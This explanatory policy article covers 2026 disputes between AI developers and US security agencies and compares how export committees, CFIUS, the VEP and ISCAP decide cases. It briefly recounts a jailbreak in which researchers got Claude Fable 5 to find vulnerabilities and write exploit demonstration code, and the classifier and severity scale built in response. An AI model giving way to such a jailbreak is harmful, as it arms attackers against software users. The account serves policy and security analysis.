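# Interagency panels as arbiters between AI developers and security agencies

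## Disputes between AI developers and the US government in 2026

An interagency panel is a group of representatives from several government agencies that decides questions affecting all of them. The United States has long used these panels for security questions that no single department can settle alone, such as whether a company may export a sensitive machine, whether a foreign buyer may take over an American firm, whether the government should disclose a software flaw it has found, and whether an agency may keep an old record secret. In 2026 the government began to restrict and delay commercial AI models on security grounds, and the developers had no neutral body to hear their side. An interagency panel is one candidate for that role, but whether it could be fair depends first on what the disputes were about.

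The disputes concerned frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading developers of these models in the United States. Officials regard the models as dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares them to sensors, lasers and avionics, which exporting countries already control under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The two kinds of use are especially hard to separate in cybersecurity, where an engineer might ask a model to find weak points in a bank's software in order to repair them, and a thief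 could make the same request in order to exploit them.

Adjudication means deciding a particular dispute by applying a standard to evidence. It differs from consultation, in which officials hear people's views but remain free to act as they like, and from rule-making, in which they set requirements for everyone in future. US officials consulted AI companies a great deal in 2026, but the record contains much less evidence of adjudication.

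### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The year's first dispute was over what the government could do with a model after buying it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was negotiating a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that the company asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

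The Center for American Progress dates the open conflict between Anthropic and the US government to February. Rasser recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. This designation lets the department exclude a vendor from its contracts on security grounds. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon. Emil Michael, its senior official for research and engineering, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media. Anthropic is still contesting the designation in court.

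Like most customers who dislike a supplier's terms, the Pentagon could go elsewhere. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). But the designation went beyond a lost contract, because it also forced Anthropic's other customers to choose between the company and the Pentagon. The central question was whether a supplier that insists on limits is therefore a danger to security, and the department that had just refused those limits decided the answer.

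### Executive Order 14409

The next dispute began with cybersecurity. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Center for American Progress attributes the executive order that followed to this announcement. For a time the White House seemed likely to adopt a strict policy. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in May that the White House was studying a security review before release, which he compared to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs.

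President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after a postponement. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is milder than earlier drafts, which had set 90 days of early government access to new models, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final version sets 30 days. Most of the order concerns the defense of government networks, but section 3 and some general provisions at the end matter for disputes with developers.

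Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, to set up a system for assessing models. The Pentagon was to act through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence and protects military networks, while CISA defends civilian networks. Both are security agencies, meaning the defense, intelligence and homeland-security parts of government. The three departments had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and, through its standards institute, the Commerce Department.

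Under section 3(a), the agencies develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes that determination "in consultation with" the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA and other Pentagon representatives as appropriate, none of whom has a vote or a veto. The NSA Director does not have to consult Commerce or the Treasury at this step, although both help to build the process. The phrase "such a determination" could mean setting the general threshold or deciding the status of each model. A legal commentary on Mondaq takes the wider reading, which gives the NSA Director final authority over which models meet the threshold. Developers and researchers receive the assessments "as appropriate", so the agencies decide how much a company learns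 about its own case.

Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework that the departments design with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", a step that comes before the public launch. The order does not limit how long the model may then stay with those partners, so it does not limit the total delay. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners. The clause does not cover the case that matters most for adjudication, in which officials object to what they find during the 30 days and the developer thinks they are wrong.

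Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The words "in this section" narrow the promise considerably, because it applies only to what agencies can do under section 3. Section 5(a) preserves whatever authority other laws already give to each department. A department could therefore continue to use an older power over technology, and one department did so ten days later.

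Under Section 5(c), the order does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that anyone could enforce against the United States. Most executive orders include this provision, so it shows no special hostility to AI companies. But it means a developer cannot rely on the order to demand a hearing, an explanation or a decision by any date. If an agency ignored the order's procedure, the company would have to base any complaint on another law.

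### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations doing defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had spent the preceding weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the British government's AI security institute and several private organizations, for thousands of hours in total.

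Three days after the launch, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent, typically through an unusually worded request. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behavior, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. In response to the researchers' prompts, Fable identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

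At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a license before providing Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Commerce acted through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the rules on "deemed exports", which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it. Lawyers dispute whether those rules cover someone who only types questions into a model on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the directive on June 23.

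As written, the order did not restrict American users. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic complied and objected on the same evening. It said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. The company argued that other models on the market could find the same flaws without any jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set by statute.

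Commerce did not publish its letter, so outsiders have to infer its technical case. Because Fable and Mythos were one model, a complete bypass of Fable's safeguards would have given any customer the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic ranks above all but the most skilled human security experts. An official with an unverified report on a Friday afternoon could reasonably fear that the bypass went further than the report showed. Later evidence points against that fear. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including one from a rival American developer and Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese one, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, down to the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the results. It also reported that researchers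 at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's center for testing AI models, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Neither finding shows what officials knew on June 12, and Rasser notes that it remains unclear whether any third party had validated the claims by then.

The two sides negotiated for the rest of the month. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for either model, and on July 1 the company restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days, but ordinary users lost access for about 19, which is why published counts differ. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

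In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power and staff for joint research. The published terms contain no finding on whether the original order was justified.

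An adjudicator would have had difficulty ruling on the dispute, because the industry had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic pointed this out and began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do, how many different attacks it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. The scale came too late for the June dispute, and the companies drafting it make the products it would be used to assess, but someone other than the parties could apply it to evidence.

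### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the largest of which is called Sol. It showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 was partially approved, OpenAI opened the models only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who was taking part. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch.

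No agency issued an order, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Whether it was voluntary depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls served as an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing makes this plausible, since OpenAI agreed to the request while Anthropic's best models were still largely offline by government order. OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step" and the strongest path to wide availability within weeks. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have sincerely preferred to cooperate while also knowing what had happened to Anthropic when it disagreed.

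Besides asking for a delay, the administration would approve the preview's customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. The concerns behind the request came from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director's office. The criteria for approving a customer were not public. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack without human help. The company conceded that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. On July 8, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

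### From the August framework to the December deadlines

All this happened before the framework in section 3(b) existed. In early August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but declined to publish it. Officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on August 4. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who attended. According to their account in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". The definition excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. On September 9 a group of advocates was still asking the President to release the text.

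On September 29, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", and its central commitment is to "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The companies promise to police themselves, and the accord mentions future "laws or regulations" without specifying any. An order of the same day made "Super Intelligence" the government's official term for AI, and CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn.

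On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had attacked Amodei in the spring. The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period that runs to mid-February 2027. It discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael's assignment is to build the system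 through which companies warn the government of breaches, jailbreaks and similar incidents.

The task force somewhat resembles an interagency panel, since its leaders come from several agencies and its subject concerns all of them. Its tasks reported so far are advisory and coordinating, and they include no procedure for a company to contest a restriction. If the group did start to hear cases, Anthropic would face a vice chair who is one of its fiercest opponents.

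On December 3 the task force and the six companies set deadlines for the accord. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). These auditors check a company against its own controls. If the auditor is satisfied and the Commerce Department is not, the accord gives neither of them final authority.

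### Three kinds of dispute

The events of 2026 raise three separate questions, and a body well suited to one of them may be poorly suited to another.

| Question in dispute | Main case in 2026 | Who objected | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the developer release the model, or keep it on sale? | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 12 | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Who may have early access? | GPT-5.6, from June 26 | Two White House offices | The administration, customer by customer |
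| What limits may a developer put on government use? | Anthropic's contract talks, from February | Pentagon | Pentagon |

Disputes over release are largely about technical questions that laboratories can test, namely what a model can do that other available tools cannot, and how easily someone can defeat its safeguards. In June the Commerce Department raised the objection, wrote the restriction, negotiated the remedy and judged the remedy satisfactory. The government's testers at CAISI belonged to the same department. Anthropic argued its case during those weeks with some success, but it could do so only to officials who had already acted against it.

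Early access requires someone to choose which hospitals, banks, software companies and agencies get a powerful tool before everyone else, and for how long. Testing the model helps little with that choice, which depends on how much officials trust each applicant and how much good the applicant could do with a head start. The reports on GPT-5.6 do not identify the office that ruled on each customer, so it is safer to conclude that the White House both objected and decided than to attribute both roles to one official. The overlap is more specific under Executive Order 14409. The NSA Director decides which models count as covered, which brings them into the early-access scheme, and also runs an intelligence agency with its own use for software flaws.

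In the dispute over limits on use, the developer wanted the restriction and the government resisted it, which reversed their usual positions. Benchmarks cannot settle whether a private company should have the authority to forbid a military use that the law allows, because the two sides can agree on every fact about Claude's abilities and still disagree. The Pentagon settled the matter by treating the request for limits as itself a security risk, which turned a disagreement over contract terms into the kind of finding that security agencies are used to making alone.

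## How four existing interagency bodies reach decisions

In the 2026 disputes, the officials who objected to a developer's plans generally also decided the outcome. Other security questions go to bodies that give several agencies a say: the export-license committees, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) for software flaws, and the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) for classified records.

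### Export licenses

The export system has three committees, one above another, under the President. President Nixon created the highest, the Export Administration Review Board, in 1970. President Clinton added the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP) beneath it through Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). Commerce, Defense, State and Energy are members of all three committees, and Commerce chairs each one. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA attend without a vote.

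A case begins when a company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license. BIS can decide some applications by itself, but Defense, State and Energy may each review any of them. Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the rules in force in 2026, a reviewing agency recommends approval, possibly with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must state its reasons and cite both a statute and a regulation. If it misses the deadline, the rules treat it as having no objection. An agency therefore cannot block an export just by expressing unease or staying silent. By contrast, Anthropic says Lutnick's letter in June gave no specific details of the security concern.

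Agencies agree on most applications, and only about 1% go to the Operating Committee. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to 2021 and then joined a law firm, describes its work in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* (2021). Each agency presents its recommendation, and the applicant can provide information in person during an open session, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* page. The chair, a civil servant in the Commerce Department, then decides alone. Other agencies, such as NASA and Commerce's standards institute, sometimes take part by invitation but do not vote.

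The interagency committee leaves its decisions to its chair, who is an employee of one department. Kim admits that the executive order does not explain this choice, but understands it as a way to separate licensing from politics. In Kim's account, committee members at this level are civil servants applying written rules to agreed facts, and the chair acts "most like a neutral judge". Kim argues that an agency that dislikes what the rules require should get them changed rather than seek an exception in a particular case. This is an insider's case for the design, since Kim chaired the committee for six years and was defending the process against a proposal in Congress to change it. The chair's independence also rests largely on custom, because the Secretary of Commerce appoints the chair.

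The four departments review an application with different concerns. Defense asks whether the export would strengthen a foreign military, Energy looks for nuclear uses, and State considers relations with the receiving country. Commerce is supposed to take a view across the whole government, and it often supplies the economic argument. For example, if a foreign buyer could easily get a substitute elsewhere, a denial would hurt the American seller without keeping the item from the buyer. Anthropic made much the same argument in June, when it said that other models could find the flaws Fable had found. Commerce would naturally raise that point on the Operating Committee, but in June it was the department imposing the restriction, so no agency had the job of raising it.

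Under the U.S. Code, three categories of cases "may be decided by majority vote" of the committee instead of by its chair: those about the hot sections of jet engines, commercial communication satellites, and "emerging or foundational technology". Congress added the last category in 2018, and it covers technologies that the government identifies through a separate interagency process as essential to national security. If the government put frontier models in this category, the four departments could vote on a disputed license, and a Commerce official would no longer necessarily decide the outcome. The word "may" leaves some doubt about whether a vote is compulsory, although Kim describes voting as the normal method for these cases.

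The government has also changed these committees' membership to suit a technology. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption products from the list of military goods to Commerce's list in 1996, he gave the Justice Department a vote on ACEP and the Review Board for those products, and full membership of the Operating Committee (the order is in IPMall, an online archive of legal documents). His order shows that a President can add an agency to these committees without new legislation. Encryption is perhaps the closest precedent for AI, because it was commercial software with obvious civilian uses that security agencies wanted to restrict.

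A department that disagrees with the Operating Committee's chair can appeal to ACEP. The appeal must be in writing, cite a statute and a regulation, and come from a Senate-confirmed official or someone properly acting in that position. ACEP's members hold roughly the rank of assistant secretary, and a political appointee from Commerce chairs it. They decide by majority vote. According to Kim, the Operating Committee chair's decision stands if the four voting departments split evenly, so overturning it requires three votes. ACEP also has a broader purpose than the Operating Committee, because it takes cases where the rules are unclear and gives guidance for similar future applications.

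A department that loses at ACEP can appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, where the four secretaries or their deputies vote and the Secretary of Commerce presides. The head of the department has to sign this appeal. If the department loses again, its head can write to the President. Appeals seldom reach even the Board, probably partly because each step requires a more senior signature and a cabinet secretary will not want to spend time on a minor license.

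Only agencies can escalate a case this way. When BIS intends to deny a license, it notifies the company, which can reply to contest the decision. If the denial becomes final, the company can appeal to the official who heads BIS, but not to ACEP or the Board. If Defense opposes an application and the chair sides with Defense, the applicant will get a second interagency hearing only if Commerce, State or Energy appeals.

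The committees also start work only after a company applies for a license. In June Anthropic objected to needing a license at all, and the Operating Committee does not hear that kind of objection. If Anthropic had applied for a license to serve foreign users, the other departments could have reviewed the application, and a disagreement among them would have gone to the committee. The application would not have gone to the committee if the departments had all agreed with Commerce or had not responded.

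The End-User Review Committee, a related export body, does accept requests from companies that want a restriction lifted. It consists of the same four departments and sometimes the Treasury, and it maintains the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other organizations that Americans need a license to supply. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, the committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A listed company can submit evidence with its removal request, which every member agency must review and vote on. Member agencies can appeal the result to ACEP, but the company cannot. Under similar rules, an AI developer could have a formal right to be heard but little chance of winning.

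### Foreign investment

CFIUS has a firmer legal basis than the export committees. An executive order created it in 1975, according to CFIUS's own legal history. In 1988, amid concern about Japanese purchases of firms linked to defense, Congress gave the President the power to block foreign acquisitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) describes how two later controversies enlarged the committee's role. Congress wrote the committee into law in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy commercial operations at six US ports. In 2018, in response to concern about Chinese investment, Congress extended the committee's reviews to some minority investments and land purchases.

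The Secretary of the Treasury chairs the committee. Its other eight members are the heads of State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy and Justice, the US Trade Representative, and the director of the White House science office. The Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals involving farmland or food. The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat in each case but has no vote.

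The companies usually start the process themselves. Under the U.S. Code, any party to a deal within the committee's jurisdiction can begin a review by sending a written notice, and the committee can also open one itself. Companies must file for some deals involving foreign governments or critical technologies. In other cases they file to get a safe harbor, meaning that once the committee has cleared a deal, it can reopen the matter only in limited circumstances. A developer that submits a model under Executive Order 14409 gets no equivalent assurance, and Fable was restricted in June even after weeks of government testing.

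The President may block a deal only after finding that there is credible evidence the foreign buyer might do something that threatens national security, and that no other law gives adequate authority to deal with the risk. The committee divides the risk into the threat from the buyer, the vulnerability of the American business, and the consequences if the buyer exploited that vulnerability. A jailbreak dispute would fit this scheme fairly well, since an official would have to say who might use the technique, how easily it gets past the safeguards, and how much damage would follow.

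The White House's *Further Amendment of Executive Order 11858* (2008) contains the committee's operating rules. For each case, the Treasury designates a lead agency to work alongside it. Any member can make its own inquiries but must talk to the companies through the lead agency or in its presence. If a single member tells the chair that a deal threatens security and that nobody has dealt with the threat, the committee has to move from an initial review to a full investigation, but that member cannot block the deal on its own.

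The order does not explain how to count votes, and in practice members seek consensus. The law firm Linklaters notes that they work very hard to reach it, because the committee must otherwise refer the deal to the President. The committee also seeks consensus on internal matters. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, recommended that the Treasury write down a common procedure for enforcing the committee's agreements with companies, and found that the Treasury needed the members' consensus to adopt it.

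When members see a risk but do not want to stop a deal, they can seek a mitigation agreement, in which the companies accept conditions. The agency that wants the conditions must first give the committee a written statement identifying the risk and the measures reasonably necessary to reduce it. If the committee approves, the lead agency negotiates with the companies and a designated agency monitors whether they comply. In 2025 the committee adopted such measures for 25 of the 207 full notices it received, and at year's end it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

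The end of the Fable dispute looked much like a mitigation agreement. Anthropic supplied a new classifier and made several promises, and Commerce dropped the license requirement. But an agency on CFIUS must present its reasoning to eight other members before it can propose terms to a company. Nothing published about the June negotiations suggests that Commerce had to persuade any other department that its terms were necessary.

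The order also lets member agencies make contracts with companies that have a deal under review, but they may not tie their contracting decisions to how they will act in the committee. The Pentagon, for instance, could not offer to support an acquisition in return for better terms in a separate defense contract. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the department both negotiated the contract and made the security finding, and no comparable rule kept the two separate.

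The committee must send a case to the President when it recommends blocking the deal, when it cannot decide what to recommend, or when it wants the President to decide for some other reason. For example, Khalil (2024) reported that on December 23, 2024, the members failed to agree on the security risks of the proposed sale of U.S. Steel to Nippon Steel of Japan for nearly $15 billion. The decision went to President Biden, who already opposed the sale. Linklaters reports that the companies submitted another offer of commitments on December 30, but by then the committee had finished its work and half of the President's time to decide had passed.

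Biden blocked the sale. President Trump later reopened the review and reversed the order, with a national security agreement that gives the government some rights in U.S. Steel. The terms had changed by then, but the case still suggests that when agencies cannot agree, the outcome may depend more on who is President than on the evidence the committee has gathered. An AI panel that worked by consensus would have the same weakness, and it would probably deadlock in the cases where a company most needed an impartial decision.

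### Software vulnerabilities

The VEP deals with software flaws that the government has found and the software's maker does not yet know about. An intelligence agency can use such a flaw to break into an adversary's computers. But until the maker repairs it, everyone else who runs the software remains exposed to any other government or criminal that finds the same flaw. So officials face the same mix of offensive and defensive uses that made Anthropic's Mythos controversial.

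The government's 2010 policy on these decisions was classified. The White House published a new charter in November 2017. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, attributes the publication partly to criticism after reports that major cyberattacks had exploited flaws the government had kept secret.

Only a government agency can start a case. It submits a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it. The NSA, as executive secretariat, receives the submission and circulates it to the other agencies. An agency with an interest at stake, or "equity", says so and states whether it agrees with the recommendation. The agencies then try to reach a consensus. The Equities Review Board makes the decision and can ratify what they have agreed or vote on it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity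 Flaws*.

A National Security Council staff member chairs the board. Ten departments and agencies have seats: the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, Commerce and the CIA. The NSA administers the process and has its own interests in it, since it takes part as a component of the Defense Department.

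The charter favors disclosure unless the government has an overriding reason to keep a flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It lists considerations in four groups:

- Defensive considerations include how widely people use the product, how likely an attacker is to discover the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users could protect themselves.
- Intelligence, law enforcement and operational considerations concern how valuable the flaw is to the government and whether it could get the same results by other means.
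- Commercial considerations concern the damage to the government's relations with industry if companies learned that it had known about the flaw.
- International considerations concern the effects on relations with other countries.

Some of these questions, such as how easily others could discover a flaw, also appear in Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks. The charter does not assign a weight to each answer, so two officials could agree that a flaw would be very useful to the NSA and very dangerous to hospitals, and still disagree about whether to disclose it. A published list of criteria does make it harder for officials to overlook a consideration.

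If the board cannot reach a consensus, its members vote on a preliminary decision. An agency with a stake in the flaw can contest the result through the National Security Council's usual channels, and the dispute can go as far as the President. The software's maker has no part in this process. According to Wiley's summary, private companies do not sit on the board because it is an internal government review. The maker usually does not know that a case exists, so it cannot offer evidence about how many customers use the product or how hard a repair would be. Commerce and Homeland Security can raise these points, but only from what they already know.

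The charter exempts some flaws from the board's review if they fall under certain agreements with partners or involve sensitive operations, and a classified annex contains the details. An agency that relies on an exemption records the flaw itself and reports it to the board's chair. Because agencies sign many of these agreements, they partly control which flaws other departments can review. A similar exemption in an AI panel could matter a great deal, since officials who wanted to avoid a hearing could say that their evidence about a model came from a foreign partner or a secret operation.

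### Classified records

President Clinton's 1995 order on classified information created ISCAP. The Information Security Oversight Office, which belongs to the National Archives and oversees the government's classification system, published the panel's first bylaws in *Classified National Security Information* (1996). President Obama replaced Clinton's order in 2009 but kept the panel. The office published the newer rules in *The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Bylaws, Rules, and Appeal Procedures* (2012).

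State, Defense, Justice, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor each appoint one senior official as a member. The President picks the chair from among the members. The head of the Information Security Oversight Office acts as executive secretary, and that office's archivists and classification specialists prepare the file for each appeal, rather than the agency that wants to keep the information secret.

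The panel has three main kinds of work. It rules on agencies' requests to keep records secret after 25 years, when they would otherwise be declassified automatically. It hears challenges from people who lawfully hold classified information and think an agency should not have classified it. It also hears appeals from members of the public, such as historians and journalists, who have asked an agency to declassify a record and been refused. They must first appeal to the agency itself, but can go to the panel if the agency doesn't answer within a set time.

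The second route might already be open to some employees of AI developers. Under Executive Order 14409, an employee with a security clearance might receive a classified assessment of their company's model. In principle, the employee could challenge the assessment's classification, first at the agency and then at ISCAP. But ISCAP would rule only on whether the assessment should stay classified, and could not correct errors in it.

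On appeal, the panel decides whether the information still meets the standards in the President's order. For most information, the test is whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security that an official can identify or describe. Older records have to meet narrower tests. The panel can uphold the agency's decision, reverse all or part of it, or send it back for reconsideration. A partial reversal lets members release most of a document and withhold the few lines that still need protection.

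Each member has one vote, and at least five members must be present. An ordinary motion passes with a majority of those who vote, but a decision to reverse an agency needs a majority of everyone present. An abstention therefore counts in the agency's favor. Suppose six members attend, three vote to release a document, one votes against, and two abstain. An ordinary motion would pass with those votes, but the document stays classified because a reversal needs four.

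The bylaws do not require members to step aside when the panel reviews their own department's decision. The CIA has no permanent seat, but its director may appoint a temporary voting member whenever the panel considers information that originated with the CIA. That representative may understand better than the other members why an old document is still sensitive, but could explain this as a witness, without a vote.

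If an agency loses, its head has 60 days to petition the President, through the National Security Advisor, to overrule the panel. The information stays classified in the meantime. This rule and the voting rule were still in force in 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The bylaws do not provide this appeal to members of the public who lose.

### Disputes among agencies and disputes brought by outsiders

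The table sets out the main rules of the four bodies.

| | Export committees | CFIUS | VEP | ISCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order of 1995; the Review Board dates from 1970 | Executive order of 1975; statute since 2007 | White House charter of 2017 | Executive order of 1995; now an order of 2009 |
| Chair | Commerce | Treasury | National Security Council staff | A member chosen by the President |
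| Regular members | Commerce, Defense, State, Energy | Nine departments and offices | Ten departments and agencies | Six, plus the CIA for its own information |
| How a case begins | A company applies for a license and agencies disagree | The parties to a deal file a notice, or the committee acts itself | An agency submits a flaw | Mostly by an outsider's appeal against an agency |
| Standard | Export regulations and written policy | Threat, vulnerability and consequences for national security | Four groups of considerations, without fixed weights | The classification standards in the President's order |
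| Decision | Operating Committee chair alone, or a vote in listed categories; majority at higher levels | Consensus | Consensus, or a vote if that fails | Majority; a reversal needs a majority of those present |
| Appeal by an agency | ACEP, then the Review Board, then the President | Failure to agree sends the case to the President | National Security Council, then possibly the President | Agency head petitions the President |
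| Appeal by an outsider | To the head of BIS, after a denial | None within the committee | None | The panel itself is the appeal |

Intelligence agencies supply information to the export committees and CFIUS but vote only in the VEP and ISCAP, which deal with those agencies' own tools and secrets. Executive Order 14409 gives an intelligence agency more power than any of the four bodies does, because it gives the other agencies no procedure for appealing the NSA Director's decisions on covered models. The chair of the Operating Committee also decides alone, but any of the departments can take that decision to a vote.

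Who counts as a party to a dispute matters even more for AI developers. The Operating Committee and ACEP exist to settle disagreements between departments over a company's application. The company may speak at one stage, but the committees stop work as soon as the departments agree, even on a denial the company thinks is mistaken. Companies have no part in the VEP. These arrangements can still protect a company's interests when another agency shares them. Commerce may argue that a restriction on chips would only help foreign competitors, and Homeland Security may want a software maker to know about a flaw. But the protection depends on that agency's priorities, which may change with a new secretary or President.

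CFIUS gives companies a larger role. They start most cases, answer questions, negotiate conditions and receive the outcome in writing. The committee's members negotiate for the government and decide whether they can accept the deal, so the committee does not judge between a company and an agency. This process could suit a developer that wants permission to release a model and will accept conditions. It would be less suitable for a developer that thinks an agency has misjudged the evidence, because that agency would be one of the members that must agree.

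Of the four bodies, only ISCAP regularly hears outsiders argue that a security agency was wrong and can reverse the agency on that basis. A historian can bring a case to the panel without the support of the State Department or anyone else. If a similar panel had existed for AI in June, Anthropic could have challenged the Commerce Department's order directly, and officials from several other departments would have voted on it.

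ISCAP's procedure would need large changes to work for frontier models. Its appellants usually have not seen the documents they request, so they can say little about whether releasing a particular paragraph would be dangerous. A developer knows its model better than the government does, and can run tests, submit the results and answer an agency's claims in detail. The government may have intelligence about attackers that it cannot show the company. ISCAP mainly reviews a file, but an AI panel would have to hear technical evidence from both sides.

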